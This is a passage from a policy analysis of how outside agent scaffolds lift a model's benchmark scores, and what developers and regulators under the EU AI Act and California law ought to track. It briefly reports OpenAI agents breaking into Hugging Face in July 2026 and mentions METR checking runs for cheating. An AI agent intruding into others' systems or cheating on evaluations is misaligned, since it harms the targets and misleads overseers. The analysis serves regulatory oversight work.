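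The one-third criterion is a proxy of this kind, and the study contains no experiments testing whether a third is the right fraction. Pacchiardi and colleagues doubt that a single figure could work for every method, because some kinds of fine-tuning achieve the same change with much less compute, and removing a skill is much easier than adding one. They describe how a regulator could find better figures by applying one common method at several strengths to several models and measuring how far each capability profile moved. If compute or another proxy predicted the movement well, the regulator could turn a limit on behavioural change into a limit on that proxy.

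Somebody would still have to choose the limit on behavioural change. The study sets no numerical thresholds, treating them as a policy choice that also requires data on how many models each threshold would cover.

The study also leaves open how far to count components of the system around the model. Pacchiardi and colleagues list scaffolding and tool use among the techniques that "do not directly modify the underlying model", along with better prompts and different ways of sampling answers. On that reading, M with the framework is still M. But a tester who ran M with a basic scaffold and then with the framework would find a different capability profile, although the weights had not changed. The tester has to use the same scaffold to find out whether two sets of weights differ, but has to use the new one to find out whether the public can now do more with M. The second test measures the change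 that worries a regulator, but the study doesn't address whether the law should count that change.

### Dividing the credit for a score of 74

A regulator could also try to work out how much of M's score is due to M. Suppose a much weaker model scores 20 with a basic scaffold and 22 with the new framework, while M scores 60 and 74. Switching from the weak model and basic scaffold to M and the framework adds 54 points. How much the framework seems to contribute depends on which change is made first. If M replaces the weak model first, M adds 40 points and the framework adds 14. If the framework is added first, it adds 2 points and M adds 52.

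A fair compromise is to average over the two orders:

model's credit = (40 + 52) ÷ 2 = 46

scaffold's credit = (14 + 2) ÷ 2 = 8

This average is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the MVP?*, used it to divide credit among an agent's planning, reasoning, action and reflection parts. Each part had a default and a replacement version, and they tested all 16 combinations.

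By this calculation, M accounts for 85% of the 54 points. M gained 14 points from the framework after release, while the weak model gained only 2 from the same framework. The other 12 points therefore depended on something M had and the weak model lacked, perhaps an ability to follow a long plan or notice its own mistakes. The developer trained that into M, and the framework gave M a chance to use it.

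The opposite reading is also reasonable. M scored 60 before the framework was added and would have stayed below 70 without it. Since a legal threshold depends only on whether a score reaches it, a regulator could give one unit of credit for a score of 70 or more and none for anything less. The weak model fails with either scaffold and M fails with the basic one, so only M with the framework passes. Whichever of the two is added last gets all the credit, so averaging over the two possible orders gives M and the framework half each.

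The split also depends on which model M is compared with. If M replaced a model that scored 50 with the basic scaffold and 62 with the framework, the total gain would be 24 points, with 11 attributed to M and 13 to the framework. The framework would now account for more than half of the gain, although neither it nor M has changed.

| Way of dividing the credit | Model | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold added last | 74% | 26% |
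| Scaffold added first | 96% | 4% |
| Average of the two orders | 85% | 15% |
| Average, with a comparison model that scores 50 and 62 | 46% | 54% |
| Average, counting only whether the score reaches 70 | 50% | 50% |
| Share of the variation among the four scores | 95% | 5% |

The last row uses a method from *MedicalHarness* (2026), which squares the differences between scores and attributes any special fit between a model and a scaffold to the scaffold. The scaffold's share is still tiny because squaring gives even more weight to the larger differences between models. A regulator would be wrong to read "95%" as the model's share of responsibility.

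The framework also combines several contributions. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports tests of a small model with all 32 combinations of five scaffold parts. On questions that require linking several facts, tools accounted for most of the benefit, and adding planning made results worse on average. On school mathematics, the model got 43% of answers right with tools, reasoning and reflection, but only 24% with all five parts. If most of M's gain came from a web browser inside the framework, the people who wrote the rest of it could reasonably ask why they should carry the duties.

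### How real scores divide

In the best estimates from public data, the model accounts for more of the variation in ability than the scaffold does. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and estimated how much of the variation came from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. Across all the runs, the scaffold's share was 38%, but 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the data could hardly separate the two. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, models and scaffolds overlapped more, and the shares were 88%, 8% and 4%.

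These figures don't show that models cause 81% or 88% of any particular gain. Teams choose a model and a scaffold together, and the SWE-bench runs date from late 2023 to September 2026, when models improved enormously. A sample that mixes very weak and very strong models will give the model a large share. The scaffold's share would probably be higher among models of similar strength, which a regulator has to tell apart near a threshold.

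*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues for the importance of the scaffold. It cites results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with one scaffold and 34% with another, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. The models were 22 points apart with either scaffold, and both scored 34 points lower with the second. Averaging over the two orders in which the model and scaffold could be changed would therefore give the scaffold more credit than the model. However, one scaffold was designed for software work and the other for general use, so the lower scores may mostly reflect an unsuitable setup.

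Some scaffolds suit one model much better than another. In Bulut's data, an agent from the software company EPAM gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its best result, 53%, and GPT-4o one of its worst, 26%, although GPT-4o reached 38% to 39% in two other scaffolds. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that adding worked examples tripled the gap between two Claude models, though with only 15 tasks this is a difference of about two tasks. When the benefit comes from the fit between a model and a scaffold, no calculation can determine which of them it belongs to, and the Shapley value splits it equally by convention.

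### What each view needs to be true

People who would count only the developer's own work need M's status to depend on its weights and how they were made. They could concede that M deserves most of the credit for the 74, but this would weaken their claim that the developer did not contribute to the gain. Their case would be stronger if the framework helped every model equally. If the weak model had gone from 20 to 34, the framework would get 14 points of credit in either order, and M would have contributed nothing special to the improvement. A regulator can check this by running the framework with a range of weaker and stronger models.

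Basing status on measured capability doesn't require separating M's contribution from the framework's, as long as the law treats what people can do with M and freely available software as M's capability. Experiments can show whether the score of 74 holds up on new questions, and usage data can show whether many people have both M and the framework. Better tests can't settle whether "the model" in the AI Act includes such software, which is a question for the courts.

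Anyone who would place the duties on whoever adds the capability has to separate that party's contribution from M's. The most useful experiment would test M with other frameworks and this framework with other models. If M passes 70 with any good framework and similar models don't, M is the common factor and the case for moving the duties is weak. The case is much stronger if several models like M pass 70 with this framework and with no other. A regulator should also check whether the framework contains detailed expert instructions for an attack, since these bring in knowledge that M may lack. Removing them would show how much of the gain they produced.

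The view that developers should account for improvements in advance holds only if M had the ability at release and a competent tester could have found it. A large share of credit for M suggests the ability was there, but doesn't show that anyone could have found it. Only retesting M's original weights with the methods available at release could settle that.

Most of this evidence could come from the same set of experiments. Bulut recommends running every new model in one standard scaffold and a few strong models in every new scaffold, ideally with repeated runs. Officials could then also predict how well a model will do in a scaffold it hasn't been tested in. In Bulut's tests, such predictions missed the real success rate by 4 to 7 percentage points on average when the model and the scaffold had each already appeared in other runs. That is accurate enough to choose which combinations deserve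 attention, but M's 74 is only four points above the line, so a regulator would still have to test M with the framework.

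## What a developer can know and what it must track

Even if a court ruled that M's score of 74 with the outside framework counts towards M's status, the developer could not respond to the score until it learned of it. A duty triggered by outsiders' work is fair only if the developer knew or should have known of that work. "Knew" is fairly easy to define, but it is much harder to say what a company should have known about software that anyone can write.

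### Three standards of knowledge

Suppose the outside group posts its framework 90 days after M's release. On day 110, a public benchmark shows M scoring 74 with the framework. Someone at the developer reads the result on day 150.

Under a standard of actual knowledge, only what the developer knew counts, so its stricter duties would begin on day 150. A company would never come under these duties before it knew the facts that trigger them, but the evidence of what it knew is mostly in its own messages. The standard also leaves open whose knowledge counts. If an engineer saw the result on day 112 and didn't tell the lawyers, a regulator could reasonably argue that the company knew on day 112.

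Constructive knowledge is what a careful developer would have found. Courts use the same idea when they hold a shop responsible for a spill that had been on the floor for hours, even if its staff never noticed it. A careful developer would check how its own model does on well-known benchmarks, so the duties would begin on day 110, or a few days later if a weekly check is enough. They would not begin on day 90, because people post new frameworks all the time and the announcement alone is poor evidence of what M can do with this one.

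A duty to search goes further by requiring the developer to look for promising frameworks from the day of release and test them itself, even if nobody has reported a gain. Its duty to test this framework would begin on day 90. The stricter duties should start later, because M's score may still be unknown on day 90. If the developer has a week to notice the framework and 20 business days to test it, it would have its own result on day 125.

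A regulator could also give the developer time to check a public score before the stricter duties begin. This seems sensible, since the score of 74 might come from a single run on 45 tasks. The table shows the dates with and without 20 business days for a retest.

| Standard | Stricter duties begin if the public score is enough | Stricter duties begin after time for a retest | If nobody had published a score |
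|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Day 150 | Day 178 | When the developer happened to find out, if ever |
| Constructive knowledge | Day 110 | Day 138 | Possibly never |
| Duty to search | Day 110 | Day 125 | Day 125 |

A duty to search makes little difference to the date when a public benchmark exists, but much more when no outsider has tested the combination or those who have haven't disclosed their results.

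Existing law doesn't clearly choose between these standards. In the European Commission's text of Article 52, the two-week notification period can start when "it becomes known" that a model will meet the condition, but the text doesn't specify who has to know. What counts as careful will also change. An AI agent can now cheaply read new software repositories every night, so a developer that misses a popular framework has less of an excuse than it would have had in 2023.

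### What the EU's code makes developers watch for

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice sets detailed tracking duties only for systemic-risk models, so M's developer would have none at release. Suppose, for the rest of this discussion of the code, that M had been a systemic-risk model from the start and that its developer had signed the code.

Measure 3.5, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires the company to conduct "appropriate post-market monitoring". The company must gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Affordances are what a model's surroundings let it do, and the chapter's examples include access to tools and computing power. The company gathers this information to find out whether a risk has stopped being acceptable and whether it needs to update its Model Report, the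 safety report it gives the AI Office.

The company must take into account a list of example monitoring methods. One is to watch public code repositories, online forums, social media and known malware for signs of how people use the model. Others include public leaderboards, user feedback, rewards for people who report faults, and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. No single method is compulsory, but a company that never looked at public repositories would have trouble calling its monitoring appropriate, because M's framework would appear there.

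The chapter also sets out what has to happen when circumstances change.

| Event | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger point that the company has set in advance, such as a date or a change in the tools or computing available | Run a lighter evaluation | At the trigger point |
| "Reasonable grounds to believe" that the case for acceptable risk "has been materially undermined" | Reassess the model fully and update its Model Report | Within a reasonable time after becoming aware of the grounds |
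| The company's own deliberate change to a model, if it triggers an update | The same | Before the changed model is available |
| The model is among the company's most capable on the market | Give the AI Office an updated report | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| The company approves an updated report | Give the AI Office access to it | Within five business days |
| A serious incident involving the model | Send an initial report | Two to 15 days after becoming aware of the model's involvement, depending on the harm |

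The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days for a Model Report if the company is acting in good faith and sends an interim version.

Measure 7.6 gives examples of grounds for an update, two of which fit scaffolds closely. One is a material change in capabilities or affordances, for instance through "access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". The other is that a model's "integrations into AI systems have changed or will change materially". The developer need not have caused either change. The measure covers deliberate changes separately, which suggests that the drafters expected some changes to come from elsewhere.

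The chapter uses all three standards of knowledge. Monitoring is a duty to search, and "reasonable grounds to believe" is close to constructive knowledge. But the deadline for an update runs from when the company "becomes aware", which sounds like actual knowledge, and the company must document how its model fits into other people's systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". M's developer should have found the framework soon after day 90, but could argue that the time for updating its report started on day 150. The AI Office could reply that a company with proper monitoring would have been aware by day 110. It would then be enforcing the monitoring duty, which is better than enforcing the deadline because a company can't avoid that duty by reading less.

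The six-month update partly covers this gap, since M's report would be due again around day 180 if M were among the developer's best models. A company can skip this update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances haven't changed. A developer that hadn't looked might believe nothing had changed, but that belief would be hard to defend if a popular new framework gave the model more tools. Companies reasonably complain that fixed dates can take safety staff away from urgent work to rewrite a report on a model that has barely changed.

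Some capability gains from outside work do not require a new report. The company must leave a safety margin when it judges a risk acceptable, and the chapter lists "capability improvements after the time of assessment" among the uncertainties the margin must cover. A wider margin at release therefore reduces the tracking needed afterwards. If M's developer had shown that the risks would be acceptable up to a score of 80, the rise to 74 would not undermine its case.

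A change to one model can also affect others. The code lets a company do less work on a new model that is about as safe as an older "safe reference model". If M were the reference and lost that status because of the framework, the company would have six months to find another reference or do the work it had skipped.

The glossary defines post-market monitoring as lasting until the model is retired from the market, which leaves a gap for open weights. A developer that removed M from its own website might argue that it could stop monitoring, even though thousands of people still had copies.

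### Information for system builders

EU law separately requires developers of ordinary general-purpose models like M to share information. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 53*, a developer must give companies that intend to build on its model enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, and must keep that information up to date. The minimum contents, listed in *Annex XII*, include acceptable uses, maximum input and output sizes, and how the model can interact with outside hardware or software.

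Companies that sign the code's transparency chapter must normally answer a system builder's request for more information within 14 days, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Transparency Chapter*. They also keep old versions of the documentation until ten years after the model's release, which would help a regulator establish what a company was telling customers on a given day.

This may create a small tracking duty for M's developer. Once the developer knows that M scores 74 with a free framework, documentation that mentions only the score of 60 no longer gives customers a good understanding of M's capabilities. This argument is plausible but untested, and it applies only if the developer already knows about the higher score. It also does not apply to most open models, because developers of free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation duties unless the model has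 systemic risk.

Article 53 puts no matching duty on system builders, so a company that connects M to the framework and measures a 14-point gain doesn't have to tell M's developer. Under the code's safety chapter, signatories tell builders and modifiers how to report serious incidents, but the chapter binds only the signatories, and a higher test score doesn't count as an incident.

The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets builders complain that a model's developer has broken the rules, for example by withholding documentation. Builders must identify themselves and explain the alleged breach. The form has no obvious place to report that a model has become much better at hacking if its developer has followed the rules.

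### Little monitoring in American law

California's SB 53 has no close equivalent to the code's monitoring rules. *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (Stanford Law School, 2026) lists the absence of real-time monitoring among the law's main safety gaps. A large frontier developer must review its published safety framework at least once a year. It must also publish any material change to that document, with a justification, within 30 days of making the change (DLA Piper, 2025). An outside agent framework doesn't start the 30-day period because it doesn't change the developer's document.

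Large frontier developers also send the state summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, every three months or on another agreed schedule. But these summaries concern risk from the company's internal use of its models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Developers must also report critical safety incidents involving released models, but the California State Assembly's analysis defines such incidents as events like harm from a catastrophic risk or a loss of control that kills or injures someone. If outsiders gave a frontier model dangerous new abilities, California might not be officially told until someone had used them.

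### What each kind of release lets a developer see

How a developer releases a model has little effect on whether it can find out about a public framework. M's framework and its benchmark score are on the open internet, where a developer that releases open weights can read them as easily as one that hosts its model. The type of release matters much more for private scaffolds.

| Type of release | Public framework and public score | Private scaffold that nobody publishes |
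|---|---|---|
| Hosted, with usage logs | Can find both and estimate how many customers use the framework | Can see requests, tool calls and the length of runs, but not the score |
| Hosted, with no data retention | Can find both, but has no record of past requests to search | Sees the amount of use, and whatever automatic checks catch as requests pass through |
| Private deployment on a customer's machines | Can find both | Sees only what the contract makes the customer report |
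| Open weights | Can find both | Sees nothing |

Many scaffolds send the model the same block of instructions at every step. A developer that had downloaded M's framework could search its usage logs for that text, count the accounts using it and see how long their jobs ran. It could then test M on similar jobs. Logs from a private scaffold would be harder to interpret, but a customer whose agents worked for ten hours on security code would stand out from one whose agents answered emails.

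Developers could not run the same search on customers who had paid for no data retention. Hospitals, banks and law firms have good reasons to want this, and a law that made developers keep and read everything would make that option impossible. Developers could keep a few facts without the content, such as the number of steps in a job and the types of tool involved. From these they could tell that a customer was running a powerful agent, but not what it could do.

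When a scaffold is private, a standard of constructive knowledge would require less of an open-weight developer than of a hosted one, because even a careful open-weight developer could not have found the scaffold. This is fair to the developer, but it rewards the release method that leaves the public least protected. Lawmakers could balance this by requiring open-weight developers to leave a larger safety margin before release, while they can still withhold the weights.

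### Reasons not to look

If only actual knowledge counts, a developer can avoid duties without hiding anything by not learning about its own model. It can understaff its monitoring team or tell engineers to stop running new frameworks on old models.

Suppose a proper retest of M costs €60,000 and has a 30% chance of putting M in the stricter category, where the duties would cost €2 million. The expected cost of looking is:

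€60,000 + 0.3 × €2,000,000 = €660,000

A developer that doesn't look pays nothing unless somebody else reports the score. If the law fined developers for failing to look, and the regulator caught one in five, the fine would have to exceed €3.3 million before looking became cheaper. If the regulator caught only one in 25, the fine would have to exceed €16.5 million, which is more than the AI Act's maximum for a company with a turnover below €500 million. The example's numbers are invented, and it leaves out a company's conscience and reputation, which may matter more. But it suggests that a duty to look won't achieve much if nobody checks compliance.

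A company that knows more than its regulator can also exploit the way a rule measures performance. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds mathematically that companies can use randomness to get around some requirements, such as a minimum accuracy for the worst-served group. A rule that limits a model's best score with any scaffold seems to have the same weakness. Suppose one version of a model scores 80 with scaffold A and 50 with scaffold B, and another version does the reverse. A host that served each version half the time would average 65 with either scaffold and stay below a limit of 70, but an attacker could retry until the stronger version answered. The paper assumes that companies maximise their expected gains, so it shows what a determined company could do rather than what most will do.

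A safe harbour would remove one reason for developers not to check public scores. A developer that retested M promptly and sent the regulator the result would not be liable for the period before the retest. It would be better to start the deadline when the score is published than when the developer reads it, because that rewards companies for paying attention. If M's developer had 30 days from publication, the period would end on day 140, and a developer that first read the score on day 150 would have missed it. If the 30 days started when it read the score, it would have until day 180 and would lose nothing by reading late.

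The retest would also have to use the framework in question and a running budget that a real user could afford. Otherwise developers would run a cheap test, get a low score and claim protection. Under the code, reporting a serious incident already "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and lawmakers could extend that principle to retests.

A safe harbour can't remove the cost of complying with the stricter duties. In the EU it would add little for a model like M, because duties after designation already start only when the Commission informs the developer. It would help most under a law whose duties apply automatically once a model crosses a fixed threshold, since a developer might fear that a retest would prove it had been in breach for months.

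### Who else could keep track

System builders often learn of a capability gain before anyone else, because they test their products before selling them. A law could require a builder to report when its system scores far above the model's published result on dangerous tasks. Builders would object that the scaffold is their main asset and that the model's developer may sell a competing agent. The law could reasonably let them report the score, the test and the running budget while keeping their code private, or report to the regulator instead of the developer. The duty would have to exempt small builders and harmless gains, such as better spreadsheet work, or officials would receive thousands of irrelevant reports.

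A public register of test results could settle many arguments about when a developer learned of a result. Each entry would give the exact version of the model and scaffold, the test and who ran it, the budget, and the score. Developers would have to check entries for their own models, so the date of an entry would count as the date of notice. If M's score went on the register on day 110, nobody would need to search the company's emails to find out when it knew. A public list of the best scaffolds for hacking would help hackers, so the register would need a closed section for results in dangerous fields.

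Regulators could do some of the tracking themselves. If an official found the score on day 112 and wrote to M's developer the same day, the developer would have actual knowledge from a provable date. This is probably the cheapest remedy, but it depends on the official noticing. In a 2025 statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, the experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter warned that scanning the frontier of AI development was "nobody's job" at the AI Office. They wanted a dedicated foresight unit and an AI safety unit of 100 people. A year later, the unit in charge of enforcement had 36 people, according to Stan.

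In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). A regulator that learns of a major attack this way will probably miss an unannounced improvement in an agent framework.

The AI Office has become more active since then. On August 24 it sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those with systemic-risk models (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In November it presented a review of technological developments, covering capabilities and incidents, to the forum that advises on the Act (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Officials could also use formal requests to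 ask each developer which outside frameworks it had tested in the past six months, which would quickly show which developers were monitoring them.

Independent evaluators can track models without waiting for the developer or the regulator. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that the group occasionally evaluates models after release without the company's involvement, as it did with two DeepSeek models in early 2025. METR accepts no payment for this work. The code requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. A developer may therefore know of a score about six weeks before the public does, so a lack of public results doesn't prove that the company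 was unaware.

Evaluators may also wrongly conclude that a better scaffold has changed nothing if the model already solves nearly everything in the test. In the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, someone replying on METR's behalf accepted that the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was too long for METR's tests to measure accurately.

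### Retests of released models in 2026

One evaluator, METR, retested released models in 2026 because of doubts about its scaffolds. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) describes the comparison discussed earlier, in which the developers' own products did not significantly outperform METR's general scaffolds. Retesting took extra work, since METR had to correct scoring code that rejected right answers containing extra spaces or line breaks, and it also checked the runs for cheating. METR expects to repeat the comparison periodically as new models appear.

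The closest real parallel to M involved a much larger gain. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an agent can work out how to play unfamiliar games. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on it as of July 24, 2026, the best result of any model at the time, according to *Claude Opus 5* (2026) by ARC Prize, which runs the test. NVIDIA then built an agent system called AVO around the same model and scored 100%. If a law had set a fixed threshold of 70% on this test, NVIDIA would have taken Anthropic's model past it without changing the weights.

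Part of the gap reflects a low starting point, because ARC Prize gives every model the same minimal interface and had too little time to test Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning effort. The test also measures puzzle-solving skill rather than danger. Still, a 70-point rise is far larger than most comparisons of coding scaffolds have found, and a developer that assumed outside scaffolds no longer mattered would have been badly wrong about this test.

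OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap at its launch, but OpenAI built the better scaffold itself. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's, which keeps the model's reasoning between requests and shortens long conversations. The run in OpenAI's harness also cost less, at $18,817 against $26,098. Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness with its reasoning effort set to none. ARC Prize published both harnesses' results on launch day and will continue to publish both. This is a small version of the public register described above.

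There seems to be no public case from 2026 in which a developer retested a released model because of a third party's framework and the model's legal category then changed. A duty to track would therefore start with very little experience of how such cases go.

### How to tell whether a tracking duty works

The delay between the publication of a strong result and the developer's own retest is a better measure than the number of reports companies file, because a company can file many reports without finding anything. The AI Office could already calculate part of this delay, since the code requires every updated Model Report to include a dated changelog explaining why the company updated it. Officials would also need to know how many large gains developers had found before a customer, journalist or regulator told them.

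Regulators could test the duty directly by paying independent engineers to build 20 scaffolds that greatly improve particular models at harmless tasks, then publish them without telling the developers. Half would target models covered by the duty, and half similar models outside it. If developers retested nine of the ten covered models within 30 days and only two of the others, the duty would probably be working. If they retested both groups at about the same rate, the duty would be adding cost without making developers monitor their models more closely.

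Finding a gain is useful only if somebody acts on it, so officials should check whether developers that found real gains changed anything as a result, such as customers' access, safeguards or plans for the next release. They should also count false alarms. If a company spends most of its time retesting models for gains that vanish on the second run, the regulator should not ask for more monitoring until it has raised the minimum gain that requires a retest.
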